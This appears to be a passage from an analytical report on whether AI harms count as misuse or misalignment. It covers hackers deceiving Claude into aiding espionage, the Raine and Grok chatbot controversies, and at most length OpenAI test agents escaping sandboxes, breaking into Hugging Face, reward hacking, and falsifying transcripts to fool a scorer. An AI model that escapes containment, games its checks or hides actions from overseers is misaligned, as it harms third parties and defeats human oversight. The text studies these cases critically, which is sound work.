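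The operators' approvals would not reliably have filled the gap. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work is mostly approving a summary, and Claude's summaries contained invented findings. Huang observes that a record of many consents may not show what resulted from them, which applies to this campaign as well as to inbox cleanup.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The criminals wanted customer data, but they may not have known whose data they would get until the agents had taken it. They were targeting a kind of victim more than any particular one. Anthropic adds that such operators often do not understand the systems they are stealing from and leave the specifics to the AI.

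Delegating more of an attack to an AI does not necessarily make it more harmful. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. An investigator who blamed the model in proportion to the work it did would therefore misjudge some of the worst cases.

### Is a deceived model misaligned?

Anthropic says it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. Claude nevertheless helped with espionage because the hackers had passed the work off as legitimate, so the training failed in that limited sense. Whether the failure counts as misalignment depends on how one regards someone who is tricked into helping with a crime.

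If a man tells a locksmith that he has lost his keys and gets him to open someone else's house, criminal law calls the locksmith an innocent agent and treats the man as the burglar. On this view, Claude was likewise not misaligned, because it acted on false information that better values would not have corrected. Professional testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and Graham said that many of the tools in the campaign were the ones that legitimate defenders use. Shah and colleagues' definition supports this reading because it requires the system to cause harm knowingly. US agencies reached a compatible result in October 2026, when they decided to count actions as instructed if an adversary directs them.

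The opposite view is that Claude's later tasks should have made it doubt the claim that it was helping with a security test. Claude collected passwords, created a hidden account and sorted stolen records by their value to an intelligence service. A professional tester may need to show how far an intruder could get, but has little reason to sort records that way. Anthropic wanted a model that would notice such signs and stop. If Claude had enough evidence and carried on, it was acting against its developer's wishes, and the lie at the start would not fully excuse it.

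The two views differ mainly over what the model could see, and Anthropic's report supports both. It states that Claude carried out parts of the attacks without access to the wider malicious context, but also that Claude kept track of operations over several days and wrote documents recording the attacks' complete progress. Both statements can be true if different sessions did different jobs, or if the hackers' software held most of the overall record. The comparison with a locksmith is weakest here, because he would remember the first twenty-nine houses, while one session of a model has no information about another unless somebody passes it on.

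As in the Replit case, a rerun could help to tell misalignment from lack of ability, and here Anthropic has the records to attempt one. It could give the same model the text that a session was working from when it began sorting stolen data, and ask whether the text described an authorised test. If the model identified a crime, that would point to misalignment. If it still classed the work as an authorised test, the failure would look more like one of ability. The 2025 report describes no such experiment. It does say that Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign's data, but finding patterns in an attack that people have already identified is easier than recognising an attack while carrying out part of it.

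Even a clear result might not settle the classification. Under DeepMind's broader test of knowledge, the classification depends on whether the designers would endorse the reason for the harmful output. Here, the reason was that Claude readily believed what users said about themselves. Anthropic presumably wants some of that trust, since a model that demanded proof at every step would be of little use to honest security staff, but it did not want the trust to extend to espionage. The most defensible description is that people misused a model that was too trusting, and that nobody outside Anthropic can say how much information Claude had when it should have stopped.

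Ignorance is a weaker excuse in a case from Anthropic's 2026 report. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also had Claude help score the station's staff on criteria including political loyalty and recommend whom to dismiss. Claude objected to the political weighting, but the operator described the weighting in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

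This was still misuse, since the operator was running a covert influence operation. But Claude had identified what was wrong with the task before it helped with a reworded version. Anthropic does not say whether both requests came in the same session. If they did, Claude's objection was still in the text it was working from, so deception by the operator is a poor explanation for why it helped. If they came in separate sessions, the second may have contained no sign of the first. Claude refused the operator's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

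### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

According to Graham, Anthropic supplements the model's judgement with automated systems that look for suspicious activity, and one of them set off a human investigation within two weeks of the hackers' first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

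Two weeks was long enough for some of the intrusions to succeed. Anthropic has not published the dates of the intrusions, so it is impossible to say how many a faster response would have prevented. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had worked hard to hide its activity from the company and its purpose from the model. Magaziner thought that a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged immediately, since the person asking might want to exploit them.

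Refusing all such requests would turn away the people who repair these weaknesses, whereas flagging them lets the work continue while someone checks the customer. Flagging every one would still produce many false alarms, because security staff send such requests all day. Anthropic's report does not describe any check on whether the hackers were who they claimed to be. The lack of a check was a deployment choice, and it left Claude to judge a story that Anthropic was better placed to verify. Anthropic can also compare activity across accounts and sessions, which no single session of the model can do.

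Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks, starting to build earlier detection, and working on ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. Its report does not mention retraining Claude to be less trusting. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, which groups harms by the measures that would prevent them, Anthropic treated the campaign as misuse. But a company can add a detector faster than it can change how a model judges its users, so the model may still have needed correction.

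Monitoring has also become harder since then. In a month-long campaign in spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The account holders were paying customers who had done nothing wrong, and the activist mixed the malicious requests with theirs.

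## Chatbot harms that the developer attributed to users

Few people would object to calling GTG-1002's attacks misuse. In November 2025 OpenAI used the same word about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI was replying to a lawsuit that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, had filed in August against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. About a month after that reply, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began asking it to undress women in photographs, and Musk also blamed the users.

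### The Raine family's claim

The parents argue that ChatGPT's design caused their son Adam's death. The *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Adam began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. According to the family, it validated his despair, gave him information about suicide, and urged him to keep his thoughts from his relatives.

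The lawyers trace this to features of GPT-4o, the model he was using. It stored personal details from earlier chats by default and expressed empathy as a person would. They also say it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. They say that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

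The most specific allegations concern OpenAI's written rules for its models, now called the Model Spec. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Then, the lawyers say, OpenAI told it to give users who discussed suicide a space "to feel heard and understood", never to quit the conversation, and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked for "extra care in risky situations".

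Volunteers on crisis lines keep people talking without encouraging them to harm themselves, so the lawyers overstate the problem when they call the May 2024 rule an "unresolvable contradiction". The important questions are whether GPT-4o could do the same over thousands of messages and whether OpenAI had checked. The complaint also gives two different dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another, and Adam became a regular user between them.

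The family alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI could build a firm refusal, but cutting off a person in crisis carries a risk that withholding lyrics does not. Alerting a parent or a trained staff member would have avoided much of that risk.

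On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". When it released its next model, GPT-5, OpenAI published tests in which GPT-4o's success rate on requests for self-harm instructions was 73.5 percent over several exchanges. The lawyers contrast this with a perfect score when testers asked a single question. These figures show a weakness in ordinary use, but not when OpenAI learned of it.

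### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said that people he asked for help had ignored him, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

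OpenAI's lawyers blamed misuse only conditionally. They wrote that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Futurism reproduced the sentence from NBC News. Defendants often list every available defence at this stage because they may lose any they leave out, so the wording doesn't show how heavily OpenAI will rely on this one.

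OpenAI named three rules it said Adam had broken, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. He needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and he was not allowed to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. On the third rule, The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that the company claimed he had repeatedly disguised his intentions. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

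The referrals to crisis resources are compatible with the family's account. When OpenAI described how its safeguards can fail, it gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. A total of 100 referrals over several months is weak evidence of how ChatGPT responded in the last weeks. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but they also made him the kind of user OpenAI had written its self-harm rules for.

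It is hard for outsiders to judge whether either side has quoted the chats fairly. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had published selected portions that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what should become public.

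In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI (The National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

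### The Grok images

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X introduced a button that let users have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. The people who had posted the pictures did not have to agree. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses, and its account posted the results as replies. Some of the people in the pictures were minors.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, classified it with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the result. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

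The estimates differ partly because the two organisations counted different things over different periods. Neither estimate measures how many people were undressed without consent. The campaign group did not examine the prompts, so its total may include invented people and users who edited pictures of themselves. Even if only a small fraction of the images were abusive, that would still be tens of thousands in less than two weeks.

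Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. Later that month he added that Grok produced images only at users' request and refused to produce illegal ones, though "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results. The term "hacking" poorly describes cases in which users typed a request for a bikini under a stranger's photograph.

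On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. But Reuters reported in early February that Grok had made sexualised images for its reporters after they said the people pictured did not consent.

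Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's features. The Commission was therefore investigating the decision to release those features, regardless of what happened to individual users.

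### Who misused what

Many of Grok's users clearly committed misuse in the intent sense. They wanted a sexualised picture of a particular person, often to humiliate her, and Grok produced it. xAI offered the editing button, decided which requests Grok would accept, and gave the results an audience. Without those choices, a user who wanted such a picture would have needed another tool and somewhere to publish it.

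The sense of "misuse" based on intent doesn't fit Adam Raine's case. It is meant to distinguish people who use a system to do harm from the people they harm, and Raine was the one harmed, a child whom the safeguards were supposed to protect. If he did get around them, he may have breached OpenAI's terms, but that would not put him in the same position as a hacker who lies to Claude about a security test.

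Even the claim that he broke OpenAI's rules is less straightforward than its list of them suggests. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in a version that took effect more than six months after his death, forbid the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm under a heading about protecting people. That wording plainly covers a user who urges others to harm themselves, but when it is applied to a suicidal person asking about himself, he becomes both the offender and the person the rule protects.

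It is also unclear whether some of the Grok requests breached xAI's terms. The policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but a picture of a clothed stranger altered to show her in a bikini may not be pornographic. Months earlier, xAI had also introduced a "spicy" setting for making sexual material, so a user could reasonably have concluded that the company allowed whatever the setting produced.

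A user can also be both offender and victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The two estates sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death. The judge wrote that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

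### Foreseeable misuse

Product liability law has long dealt with customers who use products in ways the maker did not intend, such as standing on chairs or opening paint tins with screwdrivers. Under California law, a product is defectively designed if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable" use, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Makers therefore have to design for predictable misuse too. California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only when it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

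Under this rule, "unforeseeable" use is the only one of the five terms in OpenAI's answer that addresses what the complete defence requires. "Unauthorized" and "improper" use concern what the company permitted, and "unintended" use concerns what it intended. Unforeseeable use is also the hardest of the five to prove here. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide and run software to detect signs of self-harm, so it had foreseen that suicidal people would talk to ChatGPT.

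A ban in the terms of service is also evidence of foresight, because companies seldom prohibit what they haven't thought of. OpenAI could object that this reasoning punishes a company for writing sensible rules, and that it foresaw the subject of the conversations but not a user who would disguise his purpose. The first objection has some force, so a court shouldn't treat a ban as an admission of fault, but the ban still counts as evidence of foresight. As for the disguise, a safeguard fails predictably if a distressed teenager can get past it by changing his story. OpenAI's defence is stronger if the transcripts show a much more elaborate disguise.

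A maker can therefore be liable for a foreseeable use even when it is misuse in both senses of the word. Users can still be at fault too. California juries can divide fault between a maker and a careless user, and they judge a minor against a reasonably careful child of the same age. Grok's users could be wholly at fault for what they requested, and xAI could still be at fault for offering a tool that edits strangers' photographs at anyone's request, because such a tool will predictably attract those requests.

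OpenAI could also avoid the rule by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, because strict product liability applies to products. The National Law Review reported that OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the coordinated cases. In an earlier case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. If the California court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the Raines still have their negligence claims, where it also matters whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm.

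### Too agreeable, or working as designed

The family's lawyers claim both that ChatGPT worked exactly as designed and that its safeguards degraded. Both claims can support a finding of defective design, but they lead to different classifications if alignment means doing what the developer wants. By that standard, ChatGPT was aligned with OpenAI in keeping Adam talking if it did so because OpenAI wanted engagement, but misaligned in giving him help that the Model Spec prohibited. The exception is if it was unable to keep to its rules through such a long conversation, in which case giving that help was not misalignment.

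Sycophancy can also develop without anyone wanting it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree. This is a mild form of reward hacking. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

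The Raines' lawyers quote that statement as an admission, but OpenAI released the update on 25 April, two weeks after Adam died. The statement is good evidence of how training can produce flattery, but much weaker evidence about the version he used.

DeepMind's test is whether the designers would endorse the reason for the harmful output. The model was working as designed if OpenAI's staff kept its constant reassurance because it made people stay longer, but misaligned if they regarded the reassurance as a side effect and would have removed it had they known. Internal messages and test results could show which was true. They might also show that staff knew about the tendency, disliked it and released the model anyway, in which case a flaw in the model had become a deployment choice.

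OpenAI has since added parental controls. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These changes show that the company could address the problem through design and testing as well as through rules for users, though they do not prove that the earlier product was defective.

The Raine case is harder to assess if alignment means following the user's wishes, because an agreeable model gives a suicidal person what he asks for at that moment, against his interest in staying alive. The four-party view suits the case better. Under that view, an assistant is misaligned if it puts the company's interest in engagement ahead of the user's welfare, so the family's claim that ChatGPT worked as designed is a claim of misalignment.

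Grok did what its users asked, so it was aligned with them. Whether it was aligned with xAI depends on whether one judges by the company's written policy or by what the company allowed after complaints began. xAI charged for the image tools before it blocked the edits, which suggests that it was willing to accept many of them. Only a standard that includes society's wishes covers those of the women in the photographs, who were neither users nor developers.

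## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI and Musk could each blame a user for what ChatGPT and Grok did, but in this case OpenAI was developer, operator and user at once. It had built the models, chosen the test they were taking and run it on its own systems. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

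Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report in which OpenAI described its own investigation. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the findings of three outside researchers whom OpenAI had allowed to investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. The accounts largely agree on what the agents did but differ on why they did it.

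### The test and the missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which it has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how well a model can hack and which safeguards it will need. In effect, the tests measure how useful the model would be to people like GTG-1002's operators.

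METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

These agents lacked three protections that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. It had also given the agents a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every task), whereas the prompt for its coding product Codex encourages a model to stay within bounds. And no second model reviewed risky actions before they took effect.

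Only the first omission, leaving out the filter, was clearly necessary, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from hacking. A reminder to attack only the assigned target would not necessarily make an agent worse at attacking it.

Without the classifiers, OpenAI depended on containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. The agents installed software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many sandboxes shared the same copy of Artifactory, so agents that were supposed to be isolated had access to the same system.

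### Warnings from May to July

The early signs came from ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory and failed. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

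| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to the run and advised that they did not need to stop it |
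| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Got out through another flaw, set up a new board and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | Did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Followed up an alert, connected its agents with Hugging Face and made the incident public |

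The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time, because the alarm came from a hacking test and concerned OpenAI's own network. But by then, as Metz and Stone point out in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI had known for a month that its models were reaching the open internet. The staff on call also understood that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. Yet OpenAI writes that when Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the message board existed or understand what it meant.

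Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the break-in. The attack came from new runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July. Their agents used a different flaw and a new board, because the rebuild had wiped the old one. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after OpenAI learned that agents had taken over Artifactory, probably mattered more.

OpenAI may have had an even better opportunity in May. The research model was in training while agents had the message board and the internet connection, so it could learn that such methods worked. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

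### The break-in and its discovery

The agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, then used leaked credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software to run their own commands on its servers. One agent, known on the board as 38148c, found the credentials on 10 July and discovered the first way to extract private data the next morning. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. The agents had administrator access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running a command on a single server. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

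METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of 533 agents active on that board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent joined.

Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data.

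Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in only because agents in a later run attacked OpenAI's own systems and read 956 secrets stored there. That activity set off an alert on 19 July, and a day later investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. OpenAI has since begun to monitor the reasoning of agents in training and tests, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI missed the attack because it was not yet monitoring this reasoning, and the agents did not need to be good at hiding from people, which METR found they rarely tried to do.

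### What the agents were supposed to do

The exact wording of the agents' instructions is not public. OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR's researchers, who worked from the transcripts, write that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

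That contradicts one early objection to OpenAI's account. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quoted the social scientist Hannes Cools, who said that the AI had "followed specific instructions." He also said, correctly, that switching off safeguards was a human decision.

The agents' chains of thought, the text in which they work out their next step, show that at least some of them understood the limit. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that hacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness. It often found agents describing their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and found none that thought the attack was part of the task.

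This is better evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, because the agents wrote it before they acted and without being asked for an explanation. It still may not include everything that influenced them.

A few agents set limits on what they would do. One judged another agent's activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. A third found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and did neither, although it kept using stolen credentials. A model that makes such distinctions can recognise a boundary, so the attack was not simply a mistake.

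None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. The second reason seems to stem partly from the set-up, since an agent in a sandbox has no colleague to call, but METR adds that agents who raised the problem did not look for a way to report.

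Once agents reached the board, they also received assignments from one another, and METR thinks some may have treated these as instructions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 did so at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or as part of a division of labour. For those agents, the board worked somewhat like a prompt injection, because text they found there changed what they were doing. But the assignments came from other copies of OpenAI's models, not from an outsider, so the attack as a whole was still model initiative.

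### How training rewarded cheating

Reward hacking is well documented in this case, whereas earlier cases only hinted at it. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found agents that had earned rewards by cheating. One had to recreate a hidden software library and could only send it inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received full credit, which strengthened its tendency to cheat.

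In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test version of a social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had unrestricted rights over the machine, and used them to change the time directly. OpenAI rewarded this too. An agent that follows the rules can't succeed at a broken task like this one, so training can reinforce only rule-breaking.

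OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common over the training runs it examined. It says it tries to repair broken tasks but cannot catch every one at that scale. It also says the boundary is hard to draw, since people often want an agent to find a shortcut.

ExploitGym then gave the trained model many more tasks that it could not complete properly. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent called PHASEONE10841 founded the main board after concluding that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. In its first message, the agent asked whether anyone had an idea.

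According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified vulnerability. That is more than the 22 percent of tasks that nobody had solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models had already produced correct flags for some of these programs by unintended routes.

The 93 percent figure alone does not prove that impossibility drove the agents to cheat. An agent stuck on its task keeps running after others have finished, so it has more time to discover a message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked, and it had given some of them far larger budgets than customers get. The agents' reasoning supplies the missing evidence, since many wrote that the task was impossible and then began to look for a way round it. Persistence helps agents with hard tasks, but an agent that persists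 at an impossible one has nothing left to try except methods outside the rules.

Reward hacking explains less of what happened next. METR found that many agents sabotaged their own tasks, or risked doing so, to collect information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have sabotaged its task. One agent with most of its budget left was reluctant to end its run for an experiment. After other agents urged it to, it reasoned that its own chances of success were already close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational.

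OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to improvised channels. During one training run, agents' sharing of information they should have kept to themselves rose sharply. OpenAI wanted its models to cooperate, but these agents did so when it had meant to keep them apart.

The training also makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from OpenAI's. Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they chose each step themselves. But OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar steps during training, and had then put the model in a test where those habits were useful.

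### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the production system prompt and the production harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It describes the experiments as preliminary, and attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to Codex's in another.

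If the result holds, the agents probably weren't driven by a fixed determination to break out, because a model with that determination would not change its behavior so much with its instructions and software. The result also counts against OpenAI, which already had a set-up that would have made the attack much less likely and used it for customers, but not for a hacking test with the filters off.

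The model may still have been misaligned. Someone who stays out of other companies' computers only when reminded either doesn't understand the rule or doesn't care much about it. The production set-up may suppress a tendency that training reinforced without removing it. OpenAI seems to agree, since it also plans to change how it trains its models.

The remaining risk is hard to judge from a ratio without knowing the starting rate. Suppose that half of all runs attacked outside systems under the research set-up. A hundredfold drop would leave one run in 200, or 100 attacks in 20,000 runs. Even one run can matter, since in July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. The words "can drop" also suggest that the figure is one of OpenAI's better results.

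OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. OpenAI also did not name the model it tested. It told METR that the research model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so the experiments may not have covered the model that led the attack. It is also unclear whether the tests included a message board full of requests from other agents, which is what drew most of the 700 agents into the attack.

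### Answers or the scorer

In July, OpenAI first said that the agents were seeking secret information they could use to cheat. In August, it wrote that they had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had what they needed. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out the formula that generates the flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.

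The agents held back the flags they had calculated because they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check their transcripts. They had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that it would fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. According to METR and Redwood, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

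METR had an AI model classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution, and it could also show how the scorer had treated that attempt.

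The order of events is stronger evidence than the percentages. Agents that can calculate every flag have little reason to steal flags, and many of these agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation fits the beginning of the search somewhat better. The agent that founded the board first asked for Hugging Face credentials because it had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. OpenAI also reports that its models tried to trick automated graders, so the two accounts differ mostly in how much of the attack they attribute to the aim of tricking graders.

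Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but they call for different precautions. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions out of reach. If they wanted to defeat a check, their belief that the scorer was strict helped drive them to attack, and a stricter scorer might give future agents more reason to attack.

The second motive also involves deception. The agents developed ways to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found false entries of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases METR saw were small tests, and when the agents reasoned about tampering, they considered the automated scorer and never people.

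METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their text. They say that, apart from redactions they mark, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They admit that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the reading for them, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

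OpenAI could examine far more, including the training records, but it was investigating itself. That same week, Axios reported, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the incident. METR did not verify OpenAI's claims, so the findings about training depend on the company's own account. They are still fairly credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing evidence that it rewarded cheating. The hundredfold drop calls for more caution because it makes OpenAI's products look good.

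### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI sums up the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray.

The agents were misaligned: they did something their developer did not want, many of them knew it, and they could have refused. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a much clearer case of misalignment than Replit's deleted database or Claude's part in the espionage campaign. No deceptive user shared the blame, and the agents could still see their instructions.

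"Outlier" is accurate about the scale. OpenAI still calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models in a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The word fits the causes less well, because the conditions behind the incident had occurred together before and were likely to do so again. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to cooperate. It could have seen from its own test results that no model ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents had been building message boards since May, while working on spreadsheets and protein files. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

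The phrase also leaves out the choices people made about deployment: a shared service, a prompt without the usual limits, the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI discusses most of these elsewhere in its report, as lessons for security, but its summary of the causes covers only the tasks and the models. OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It has announced both better sandboxes, which follow from the earlier view, and better training, which follows from the later one.

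## Test agents that attacked real organisations: the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute cases

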